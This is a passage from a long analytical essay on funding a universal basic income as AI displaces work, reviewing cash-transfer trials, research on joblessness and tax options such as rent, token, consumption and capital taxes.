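A year and a half after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were consuming 13 percent more, mainly because they earned more in wages. Local firms sold more without investing much more. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50, a multiplier of 2.5. They also estimate that people spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on local production. At that rate, the first three rounds of spending alone add up to $1.78 for each dollar transferred.

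Prices rose by 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the most money was arriving. Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that prices rose so little because many businesses had time to spare. The average firm outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, and in most shops and workshops the owner worked alone. A miller who spends half the morning waiting for customers can serve twice as many without buying a second mill.

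The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. A bigger problem in applying the result to a basic income is that foreign and other outside donors paid for the transfers, so the taxpayers' side of the formula above was missing from the local economy. If other villagers with the same spending habits had paid, the first round of extra spending would have been about zero. The payments were also temporary and went only to poor households. The experiment is good evidence that cash can put idle businesses to work, but a multiplier of 2.5 is far too high to expect from a national basic income funded by taxes.

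### The OpenResearch trial

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative American trial, which took place around Dallas and Chicago. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their household incomes averaged $29,900 before the trial, so the $1,000 payment raised household income by about 40 percent. At the end, 96 percent still answered the survey. The researchers also had employers' records of earnings and a phone app that asked people how they had spent their day.

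| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|
| Share of participants in the labour market | down 4.1 percentage points |
| Participants' working time | down 1 to 2 hours a week |
| Participants' own income, without the payment | down about $1,800 a year |
| Household income, without the payment | down about 28 cents per dollar received |
| Quality of jobs | no improvement |
| Wellbeing | higher in the first year, then no different |

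Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their partners cut back on work by about as much as they did. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant rise in degrees or new businesses, although participants said they were more interested in starting one. Supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the money to retrain, start a business or hold out for a better job.

The 28-cent drop in household earnings matters most for spending, because it means each dollar of the payment raised a household's total income by only about 72 cents. Participants saved little, but even if such households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, a dollar of the payment adds about 65 cents to their spending instead of 90.

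People who worry about the cost of a basic income tend to see these results as bad news, which is reasonable while employers want workers. But if AI has made jobs scarce, making people slightly less keen to find work is a weak objection to a policy for people without jobs. If one person with a basic income gives up ten hours of work a week, someone else may be able to take them.

The temporary rise in wellbeing is more worrying. Participants felt better only in the first of the three years they were paid. The payments began during the pandemic, which may have affected the result, though the control group lived through it too.

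### Smaller American pilots

Between 2017 and 2025, American cities, charities and researchers launched at least 122 guaranteed-income pilots, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) identifies 30 that assigned people at random and published results for employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points. In the four largest of these pilots, which included 55 percent of the recipients, the payments lowered that share by 3.2 points.

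The small size of many pilots probably explains much of the disagreement. Half of the 30 pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If about half the participants have a job, a trial with 151 recipients and 175 people in the control group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It could easily miss an effect as large as OpenResearch's, or show a large gain when there was none. The results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and effects that large in both directions are hard to believe.

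On average, 37 percent of participants also dropped out of the studies, and in a Los Angeles pilot that paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, 55 percent did. If people who found good jobs were more or less likely than others to answer the final survey, the comparison would be wrong.

A review by the campaign group Economic Security Project is more positive. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes. The organization has funded such pilots, and its review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Counting programmes also gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. Many people would have moved into full-time work anyway during the recovery from the pandemic.

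The newest results are inconclusive. In Alameda, California, where payments ran from December 2023 to December 2025, recipients worked about as many hours as the control group, but fewer worked full time and more worked part time, according to *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026). A programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that paid $528 a month to entrepreneurs with low to moderate incomes had mixed results, according to WDIV Local 4's *Study finds mixed impact from Ann Arbor’s guaranteed basic income program* (2026). In St. Louis, payments improved recipients' credit and economic security, according to WashU's *St. Louis guaranteed basic income pilot improved financial stability, study finds*.

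Some benefits are difficult to measure. Marketplace interviewed the reporter Eli Tan for *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Tan had followed people on Google-funded pilots that paid about $1,300 a month. One mother, who was attending community college, used the money to support her toddler and then took in her own mother and sister. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time. These stories can't show what the payments did on average, but they show why a recipient might value the money even if a survey found no effect on employment.

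### What these trials can't test

These trials provide little evidence about an economy in which most paid work has gone. The participants lived where employers were hiring, and the $1,000 a month supplemented their wages. A household that gets $12,000 a year on top of an income of $29,900 faces different choices from one that has only the $12,000.

The payments also had an end date. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job they might leave if the payments lasted for life. A German pilot that gave 122 people €1,200 a month also ended after three years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Essay zum Reformpaket der Bundesregierung* (2026).

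A national basic income could change rents, wages, taxes and what people think about not having a job. A trial of a thousand people scattered across 19 counties is too small to do so. The Kenyan experiment was large enough to detect effects on prices and neighbours, but it could not include the people who paid for it. Even a larger trial could not randomly abolish the labour market around its participants, so evidence about that has to come from places where work disappeared or was never available.

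### Life with money and without work

The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, about an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. Most families had nobody in work. People had far more free time, but their library borrowing fell by about half. The men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street, and many could not say how they had spent the day. One woman said that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

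Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, a place in society and something they have to do, and that people who lose their jobs miss these things even if they disliked the work. Marienthal can't prove this, because its people were also very poor. Relief payments were much lower than wages, they could run out, and a man could lose them by taking an odd job. A generous basic income would remove at least those hardships.

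From 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the same municipality. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more structure in their days, more social contact and more recognition. But they also had more money than people on unemployment benefits, so this study doesn't separate the effects of work from those of income either.

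#### Work against cash in a refugee camp

An experiment in Bangladesh did separate them. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar cannot legally work there, and only 11 percent of those in the study had worked in the previous month. Participants spent an average of eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. One group was employed to walk round their part of the camp and record what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for two months. Another group received as much money as the workers but only had to answer a weekly survey. The control group answered the survey for a small fee.

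The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures into one index. The job raised it by 0.21 units compared with the control group. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At the end, 69 percent of the workers were willing to work another week for no pay, and about three-quarters of them would have turned down $2.50 for an easier task to keep working.

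The result doesn't quite fit Jahoda's explanation. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that having company or a sense of serving the community made the difference, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of their day. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The group given cash brought home just as much money, so this feeling may come from earning the money. If it does, that is a problem for basic income.

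The refugee experiment is also a reason to take a job guarantee seriously, though the guaranteed jobs might have to be useful. The refugees' task had a visible purpose. A job might do less for the person holding it if everyone knew a machine could do the work better for a few cents. The experiment did not test this. It also gave two-month jobs to traumatized people whom the law forbids to work, and their situation is very different from life in a rich country with friends, hobbies and freedom to travel.

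#### Casino payments to the Eastern Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina offers a more hopeful example. Since the late 1990s, the tribe has shared part of its casino profits equally among its members, whether or not they work. Corinth and Mayhew leave these payments out of their review because they are a permanent policy rather than a pilot, but their permanence is the main reason they are useful for this question. Within the tribe, the payments come closer to BIEN's definition than any of the American trials.

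*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), by Randall Akee and colleagues, compared children in Cherokee families with other children from the same area, at a time when the payments were worth about $4,000 a year per adult. Parents did not work less. Children from the poorest families stayed in school about a year longer, and fewer of them committed minor crimes. These benefits are larger than most pilots have found, perhaps because the payments lasted throughout childhood. The Cherokee case supports permanent cash payments, but it doesn't show what happens when work disappears, because $4,000 a year was too little to replace a job and the casino created jobs as well as payments.

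#### Retirement

Retirement suggests that a job isn't essential to wellbeing. Millions of people stop working every year, live on regular payments, and seem content.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people in Germany as they retired. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life as before, but those who had been unemployed became much happier. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, and their daily lives had not changed much. The main difference was that nobody expected them to look for work any more. Unemployment may therefore hurt partly because it breaks a social rule that people should work, and that rule could fade if hardly anyone had a job.

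The refugee camp is a reason to doubt that it would fade completely. Almost nobody there had work, so being jobless was normal, and a job still helped. But the residents had worked before they fled and may have kept their old expectations. Their grandchildren might feel differently, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

Retirement isn't good for everybody. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018) that deaths among American men rise by about 2 percent at 62, when many of them claim their pensions and stop working. Retired people have also usually had decades of work, which gave them a reputation, old colleagues and a feeling that they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old who has never been able to find a job has none of these. A large enough basic income would pay that person's bills, but pensioners' experience is a poor guide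 to what the next 60 years would be like.

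## Paying for a basic income when wages shrink

A basic income that someone could live on for 60 years needs a source of money that remains when people lose their wages. Whether a rich country could afford one depends on how much its machines produce and how much of that output its government can tax.

### Gross cost and net cost

The United States has about 340 million people and a national income of roughly $32 trillion a year, or $94,000 per person. Paying everyone $12,000 a year, the amount in the OpenResearch trial, would cost $4.1 trillion, or 13 percent of national income. Paying $30,000 would cost $10.2 trillion, or 32 percent. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts the cost of a $15,000 payment at more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest, yet the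 payment would be slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

These gross figures overstate how much money moves between people, because most people's taxes would fund part of their own payment. In a population of five equal-sized groups whose incomes average $94,000, a 12.8 percent tax on all income raises just enough to pay everyone $12,000.

| Income per person | Tax | Basic income | Gain or loss |
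|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1,900 | $12,000 | +$10,100 |
| $35,000 | $4,500 | $12,000 | +$7,500 |
| $60,000 | $7,700 | $12,000 | +$4,300 |
| $100,000 | $12,800 | $12,000 | −$800 |
| $260,000 | $33,200 | $12,000 | −$21,200 |

Only about $22,000 of the $60,000, or 37 percent, moves from one person to another. If American incomes followed this pattern, the $12,000 payment would cost a net $1.5 trillion or so, and the $30,000 payment about $3.7 trillion.

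The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate. Someone in the middle group gains $4,300 overall but pays an extra 12.8 cents in tax on each additional dollar earned. Supporters who quote only the net cost leave out this higher tax rate.

A government could save money by scrapping other benefits, but many of the people who now receive them would be worse off. Dynan and colleagues note that a basic income of $15,000 would be less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit. They also cite research showing that a basic income would give childless adults who are neither old nor disabled far more money than existing programmes do.

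### The tax rate a payment requires

If a government doesn't borrow, the average tax rate it needs is:

tax rate = (basic income + other public spending) ÷ taxable income

All three amounts on the right are per head, as shares of average income. American governments at all levels spend roughly 35 percent of national income, and the table assumes they can tax 80 percent of it today. In the AI economy, income per head is five times higher, at $470,000, and the labour share is 5 percent.

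| Case | Basic income (%) | Other spending (%) | Taxable income (%) | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, no basic income | 0 | 35 | 80 | 44% |
| Today, $12,000 | 12.8 | 35 | 80 | 60% |
| Today, $30,000 | 31.9 | 35 | 80 | 84% |
| AI economy, $30,000, only wages taxable | 6.4 | 7 | 5 | 268% |
| AI economy, $30,000, half of income taxable | 6.4 | 7 | 50 | 27% |
| The same, but other spending grows with income | 6.4 | 35 | 50 | 83% |
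| The same, but only the basic income grows with income | 31.9 | 7 | 50 | 78% |

The generous payment is unaffordable today because people would earn or report much less at a tax rate of 84 percent. It could be cheap in the AI economy, but not if the government still relies on taxing wages.

The 27 percent rate also depends on other public spending per head staying at today's level while incomes rise fivefold. That would be unusual. Dynan and colleagues observe that US government spending on most things other than pensions and health care has roughly kept pace with the economy for decades.

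A fixed basic income becomes cheaper relative to the economy as incomes grow, partly because its recipients fall behind everyone else. If income per head grows by 5 percent a year, a $30,000 payment drops from 32 to about 7 percent of average income in 30 years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore recommend linking the payment to capital income. Once the payment grows with the economy, growth no longer makes it easier to afford, and the tax rate needed to fund it depends on how much income the government can tax.

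### Why the tax base has to move

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from work. If wages make up 60 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on them raises 18 percent of national income. If wages make up 5 percent, the same tax raises 1.5 percent, and even taking every dollar of wages would raise only 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show formally that the most a government can collect from wages, as a share of output, shrinks towards zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

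The government loses revenue well before that point, because it taxes capital more lightly than work. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. These households pay an average tax rate of 25.9 percent, but the extra capital income would yield only about 15 percent in tax. Dynan and colleagues reach that figure by averaging the rate on new investments that just cover their costs, around 10 percent, and the rate on larger profits and gains on existing assets, about 28 percent. The average is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion.

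This difference is worth trillions of dollars. In the scenario, faster growth leaves federal debt lower by 49 percent of GDP after three decades. If the richest fifth had received the same gains partly as pay, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

### Taxing windfalls

Raising the tax on all capital income could stop people from investing. For example, suppose a $1 million server would earn $120,000 a year, and investors need at least $80,000 a year to build it. The $80,000 is the normal return, and economists call the extra $40,000 a rent. A 50 percent tax on the whole $120,000 would leave investors with $60,000, so they wouldn't build the server and the government would collect nothing. A 90 percent tax on only the rent would raise $36,000 and leave investors with $84,000, so they would still build it.

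Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). AI may bring windfalls to people who did nothing to create it, such as the owners of scarce resources it needs. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government could tax these gains without discouraging production and use the money to compensate workers. Suppose demand for data centres raises the yearly rent on some land from $1 million to $5 million, while local workers lose $3 million in wages. A 75 percent tax on the increase would replace all the lost wages and leave the landowners $1 million better off.

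In principle, then, AI could leave nobody poorer. But land and other natural resources earn too little to fund a basic income on their own. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that these resources earn less than 5 percent of total income. Taking all of those earnings would raise at most $1.6 trillion a year in the United States, less than half the cost of a $12,000 payment.

Most of the rent from AI would probably go to companies, where it is hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. If ten firms each spend $1 billion developing a model, nine may fail while the tenth earns $12 billion. The winner appears to have an $11 billion windfall, but investors as a group have made only $2 billion on the $10 billion they spent. A 90 percent tax on the winner's gain would turn the group's profit into a loss of almost $8 billion, and few people would fund the next ten firms. Korinek and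 Lockwood point out that a tax on rents has to treat losses the same way as gains, which is difficult in practice.

### Capital, AI use, land and consumption

A government that can't isolate rents has to choose among broader taxes. One popular proposal is to tax AI use by the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes.

| Tax on | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
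|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Saving and investment | Moving capital or reporting profits abroad |
| Tokens | Using AI, including to make other goods | Counting tokens differently or buying AI from abroad |
| Computing hardware and robots | Building the machines that AI needs | Building them in another country |
| Land | Very little, because the supply is fixed | Attributing the land's value to the buildings on it |
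| Consumption | Paid work and buying things instead of making them at home | Hiding sales |

Tokens are awkward to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes the objections of the commentator Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price per token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be crushing, while a charge that the government kept adjusting to prices would soon be close to nothing.

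Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when households buy them, through an ordinary sales tax. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a carmaker using the same model to design engines would not. This keeps the tax from discouraging production. Falk and Tsoukalas's corrective tax, by contrast, is meant to discourage automation.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on all consumption to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalize people for saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If it is invested at 10 percent for a year, it buys $88 of goods, or 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5 percent.

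A tax of about 18 percent on everything American households buy would pay for the $12,000 basic income if households kept spending as much as they do now. Recipients would pay the tax too, so their $12,000 would buy only about $10,200 of goods at pre-tax prices. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, the tax would move money from people who spend a lot to people who spend little, even though sales taxes alone usually take a larger share of poor people's income because the poor save less.

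But a consumption tax is poorly suited to the problem of lost customers, because it doesn't tax the money that people leave unspent. An owner who earns $10 million and spends $1 million pays tax only on the $1 million. An income tax would also apply to the other $9 million. A consumption tax may therefore be the wrong choice when the economy is short of buyers, even if it is the best one when the economy is working at full capacity.

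Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems use most of what they produce to expand themselves. People would then consume only a small part of output, so a consumption tax would leave most of it untaxed. Taxing AI capital would be like managing a fishery, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 percent. If the capital grows by 10 percent a year, a 4 percent tax leaves 6 percent to add to the stock. With that tax, funding the $12,000 payment would require about $100 trillion of AI capital.

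### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates when AI profits alone could pay for a basic income, even if automation created no new jobs. The payment is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which costs about $3.1 trillion, or 11 percent of GDP. Government revenue comes from this formula:

revenue from AI = public share × (1 − operating costs) × AI capital's share of output

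The public share is the part of AI income that the government receives through taxes or ownership. Nayebi sets it at 14.5 percent, roughly what large American companies pay in federal profit tax, and tries operating costs of 50 percent or more of AI income. AI capital's share of output rises as AI gets better than older automation at the same tasks. With Nayebi's figures for the American economy, the productivity that AI needs, as a multiple of that older automation, works out at about:

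threshold = (0.11 ÷ (public share × (1 − operating costs) × 0.14))^0.66

The 0.14 is the share of output that automated capital would earn without any improvement from AI. The exponent reflects how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. With a public share of 14.5 percent, the threshold is five or six times the productivity of older automation. Raising the public share to a third lowers the threshold to about three times.

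The first of these results can't be right. Even if AI earned all national income, operating costs would take half, and 14.5 percent of the other half is 7.25 percent of GDP, well short of the 11 percent the payment costs. The formula reaches a threshold of five only because AI capital's share of output rises to about 150 percent, which is impossible. Nayebi's estimate that AI could cross the threshold between 2028 and 2052, depending on how fast it improves, has the same problem.

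With a public share of one third, the result is at least possible, but AI would have to account for about 66 percent of national income. This basic income therefore becomes affordable only after most of what workers now earn goes to capital. The calculation supports a weaker conclusion than Nayebi draws. Better AI could help pay for a basic income, but today's tax rates on profits would not be enough, however good AI became.

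#### Why competition makes funding harder

Nayebi finds that competition between AI companies raises the threshold, mostly as the market goes from a monopoly to three to five firms. For example, if a monopolist charges $100 for an AI service that costs $60 to provide, a one-third tax on its $40 profit raises about $13. If competitors force the price down to $65, the profit falls to $5 and the tax raises less than $2.

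But customers save $35, so they need less help. Nayebi's model leaves this out because it fixes the payment at 11 percent of GDP whatever happens to prices. Dean Baker argues for cheap AI in a column for the think tank CEPR. He says that AI companies can earn enormous profits because governments grant them patents and copyrights, and that without these monopolies most of the benefit would reach the public as lower prices.

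Lower prices help only people who have money to spend. A person without any income gains nothing from a service that costs $65 instead of $100. Competition reduces the basic income that people need, but they still need one.

### Software or hardware

A government also has to know which part of the AI industry will earn the money. Growiec and colleagues expect it to be the hardware. In their framework, production needs both thinking and physical equipment. Once AI does all the thinking, companies can copy the software onto every available machine, so computers and robots become the scarce input. Their share of income approaches 100 percent as software's share shrinks towards zero. A token tax would then raise money for a while, but later almost none.

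Growiec and colleagues conclude that a tax on capital income, including income from computers and robots, could spread income about as evenly as giving everyone a share of the capital. They also discuss a proposal to sell permits for building robots and computing hardware and divide the proceeds among citizens. Companies would find permits harder to avoid than a tax on profits because they would pay before they build. But the researchers deliberately leave out how owners respond to taxes, so their framework can't show how much investment a high tax rate would prevent.

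Wossnig assumes the opposite about where the profits go. On this view, competition drives down the profit on hardware because anyone can buy or rent similar chips, while customers keep paying extra for the best model or a trusted brand. Which view is right depends on whether good models or the machines to run them stay scarce longer. Neither outcome currently seems certain enough to base a tax system on. A broad tax on profits would still raise money if a government guessed wrong, whereas a tax on tokens or chips might not.

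### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households in an economy where robots take over routine work and AI takes over office work. Companies pay the AI's owner a licence fee worth about 13 percent of national output. Wossnig runs the model once for a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, and again for one that imports it, such as Britain.

In the importing country, the fee counts as a business expense, so the ordinary tax on company profits doesn't apply to it. The table shows what other taxes achieve.

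| Policy in the importing country | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI income earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the machines stay where they are used, but it doesn't cover licence fees for AI software. A levy on AI income works better because it applies to sales in the country, wherever the company reports its profits.

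None of these taxes comes close to paying for a basic income. In a country as rich as the United States, 5.2 percent of income is $4,900 per person, and even taking the entire 13 percent would only just cover the $12,000 payment. Wossnig considers 13 percent cautious and also tests cases in which the fee grows to a quarter or almost half of output, but all of these shares are assumptions. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money, so the large profits such a tax would target did not yet exist.

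The foreign share of capital is less certain than the revenue. It reaches 69 percent because the AI owner can only use the fees to buy assets in the country that pays them. If the owner instead spends all the fees on goods to take home, the foreign share falls to zero, but the country paying the fees invests less and its output ends up roughly 30 percent lower.

A country that owns its AI keeps the licence fees, so its main problem is dividing them. Wealth is more unequal there than in the importing country, with a Gini index of 0.60 compared with 0.54, where 0 means every household has the same wealth and 1 means one household has it all. A 5 percent wealth tax closes most of this gap because the owners live where the government can tax them, whereas the importing country can't tax fortunes held abroad.

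#### Moving profits and machines abroad

Owners might move elsewhere to avoid taxes. Dynan and colleagues warn that unless countries coordinate, taxes on capital will raise less money and harm growth more. This is a serious objection to taxing profits, but governments can also tax what a company sells to their residents.

An AI company that sells $100 million of services in Britain might spend $30 million on staff and servers there and pay a $65 million licence fee to a sister company in a low-tax country. Its British profit would be $5 million, so a 25 percent profit tax would raise $1.25 million. A 10 percent levy on sales would raise $10 million, wherever the company put its servers. But a company would owe the levy even if it was losing money, and customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

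Companies can still try to report the sales somewhere else. When Wossnig allows for this, revenue from a combination of high taxes on AI falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. AI companies might also offer less in a country that taxes them. In the simulation, this lowers output by about a fifth in the long run, though Wossnig had to cap the effect to keep it plausible. Capital flight therefore makes a basic income more expensive, but taxes on AI still raise substantial revenue.

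### Printing the money

Some people would avoid the tax problem by having the government create the money. Baker argues that fears about AI taking jobs and fears about government deficits contradict each other. If AI takes all the jobs, the economy can produce more than people can buy. Deficits cause trouble when the government spends beyond what the economy can produce. As long as there is spare capacity, Baker writes, "we can just print the money".

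This is right about an economy with idle factories, but people can lose their jobs while the factories stay busy. In the earlier example, firms can produce $100 million of goods a year, and their wage bill has fallen from $60 million to $10 million. The government prints $50 million a year and gives it to the workers.

| What owners do with their gains | Spending before | Spending after | Goods available at old prices | Effect on prices |
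|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unspent | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| Spend them all | $100 million | $150 million | $100 million | Up 50% |

Workers lose the same wages in both rows. Baker's argument holds in the first, where the new money puts idle machines back to work. In the second, the machines are already busy making luxuries and more machines for the owners, so the new money raises prices and changes who gets the goods without increasing output. Mass automation could lead to either case, because it leaves plenty of workers available but doesn't necessarily leave plenty of goods unsold.

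In the first row, workers spend the printed money and the owners save it, so after ten years the owners hold an extra $500 million. If they then spend a tenth of that in a single year, prices still rise by 50 percent unless firms can produce more by then. The government could prevent this by taxing some of the money back, but then printing has only postponed the tax. Printing money suits a slump, or the first years of a basic income, better than a permanent programme.

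The United States doesn't have much spare capacity now. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter, or 3.6 percent without food and energy. Printing $4.1 trillion a year for a basic income would add about 13 percent to national spending, and with unemployment at 4 percent, much of the added spending would probably result in higher prices.

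Baker expects AI to reduce the demand for workers gradually and doesn't claim that the economy has already reached such abundance. Some of the inflation may come from supply problems unrelated to deficits. But these figures suggest that, for now, a basic income would need tax funding.

### Countries with no AI companies to tax

A levy on AI sales gives an importing country some revenue, but the amount depends on how much AI its people can afford to buy. If a country with an average income of $2,500 collected the same 5.2 percent of output as Wossnig's importing country, it would raise $130 a year per person. A country that exports office work, such as the Philippines with its call centres, could be worse off, because AI might eliminate the wages that foreigners pay its workers and so also leave fewer people able to buy AI.

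Taxing foreign companies is also politically risky. Wossnig notes that existing levies on digital services have angered the United States, and a small country may not want to risk its exports for modest revenue.

Cheap AI may help such countries more than a tax on expensive AI. Chinese companies already give away powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these are good enough, nobody can charge much for a rival model, so less money leaves the country. In Wossnig's simulation, stronger competition cuts foreign ownership much as a tax does, but it leaves the government with no AI profits to tax. A poor country might get better medical advice and cheaper software but still have no money for a basic income.

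The remaining option is for rich countries to share the revenue. Paying all 8.2 billion people one dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, roughly 2.5 percent of world output. That is less than the United States would spend to give each of its residents $12,000, and it would make an enormous difference to the poorest people. But there is no world government to collect the tax, and rich countries now give far less than this in foreign aid. If AI's profits end up in two or three countries, a basic income for everybody else would depend on what voters and governments in those countries choose to give.

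## Whether the owners of AI would pay to keep their customers

A basic income funded by taxing the owners of AI would be much easier to introduce if the owners wanted it. Reich hopes they will come to want it, and finds it odd that Amodei, Altman and Musk haven't taken the lead in working out who will buy what AI makes. Their inaction is less surprising if a basic income would cost them more than it brought back in sales.

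### How much the rich already buy

Owners may not need other customers if rich households already do most of the buying. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, that the top tenth of Americans by income accounted for 49.2 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Zandi has since changed his method to allow for taxes, which lowered his estimate for 2025 to 45.8 percent, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The government's survey of household spending put the same group's share at 22.9 percent in 2024, half of Zandi's revised estimate for 2025.

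Both numbers have problems. Zandi doesn't observe what people buy. He uses wealth data to estimate how much each income group saves, and counts the rest of its disposable income as spending. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receives only about 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits and saves more than other groups, so its share of spending should be even lower. His argument assumes that people can spend only their income, but rich households can also sell shares or borrow against them.

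The survey probably errs in the other direction, by understating spending at the top. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, notes that it captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts and surely includes too few billionaires. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to correct this in an experimental series, *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, by scaling the survey up to match the national accounts and adding spending that its statisticians expect the biggest spenders to leave out. In this series, the top tenth's share was 25.7 percent in 2023, slightly lower than in 2000.

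Economists disagree about the trend too. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports Zandi's estimate that the top fifth now does 60 percent of consumer spending, up from 50 percent before the internet bubble of the late 1990s. In the year to early 2026, its spending grew by 4 percent after inflation, while everybody else's didn't grow. Economists at the Dallas Fed used a similar method and found a much smaller rise, from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the 2020s. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm cited in Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026), estimates that the wealthiest households' share has stayed at about 40 percent for 25 years.

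American companies today need the other nine-tenths of Americans as customers. Even by Zandi's revised figure, they do 54 percent of consumer spending, and by the survey's figure they do 77 percent. Consumer spending is roughly $22 trillion a year, so they buy between $12 trillion and $17 trillion of goods and services.

The top tenth is also a poor stand-in for the owners of AI. It contains about 34 million people, most of them doctors, managers, engineers and others who live mainly on their salaries. In the Citrini scenario, people like these are the first to lose their jobs. The top tenth's large share of spending could therefore make the economy more exposed to AI, because so many sales depend on the salaries of people AI might replace.

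### Plutonomy

The best-known name for an economy that runs on the spending of the rich is "plutonomy", which comes from three strategists at Citigroup. Kapur, Macleod and Singh (2005) told investors in *Plutonomy* that the United States, Britain and Canada had become such economies. The top 1 percent of American households received about 20 percent of all income in 2000, nearly as much as the bottom 60 percent together, so the strategists saw little sense in talking about the average consumer.

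They recommended buying shares in companies that sell to the rich, and put together a basket of 24, including Porsche, Bulgari and Sotheby's. The basket had returned 17.8 percent a year since 1985, beating world share prices by 6.8 percentage points a year. But they chose the companies in 2005, when they already knew which had survived, and the early returns come from only five of them. The basket shows that selling to the rich can be very profitable, but not that an economy could do without everybody else, because many of Porsche's customers made their money from businesses that serve the general public.

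Kapur and colleagues also found that the richest Americans' gains since the mid-1980s came mostly from enormous salaries, whereas the richest a century ago lived largely on dividends, interest and rent. In an AI plutonomy, the rich would have to rely more on income from what they own, as they did then.

Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026) calls AI an attempt at mass production without mass labour or mass demand, and predicts that it will fail. The article argues that rich people are too few to buy the abundance AI is supposed to create, and that they like luxury goods partly because such goods are rare. This is convincing for consumer goods such as handbags. If a million households of owners had to replace the spending of the other nine-tenths of Americans, each would have to spend an extra $12 million to $17 million a year. Few people could spend that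 much on clothes and restaurants, but they could easily spend it on rockets, private islands, medical research or more data centres.

### An economy that sells only to its owners

An imaginary economy has three owners, whose AI systems and robots do all the work. Ana's factories make machines. Ben's mines and power stations supply materials and energy. Carla's laboratories develop medical treatments, and her workshops build yachts. Each owner sells $100 billion of output a year, half to each of the other two.

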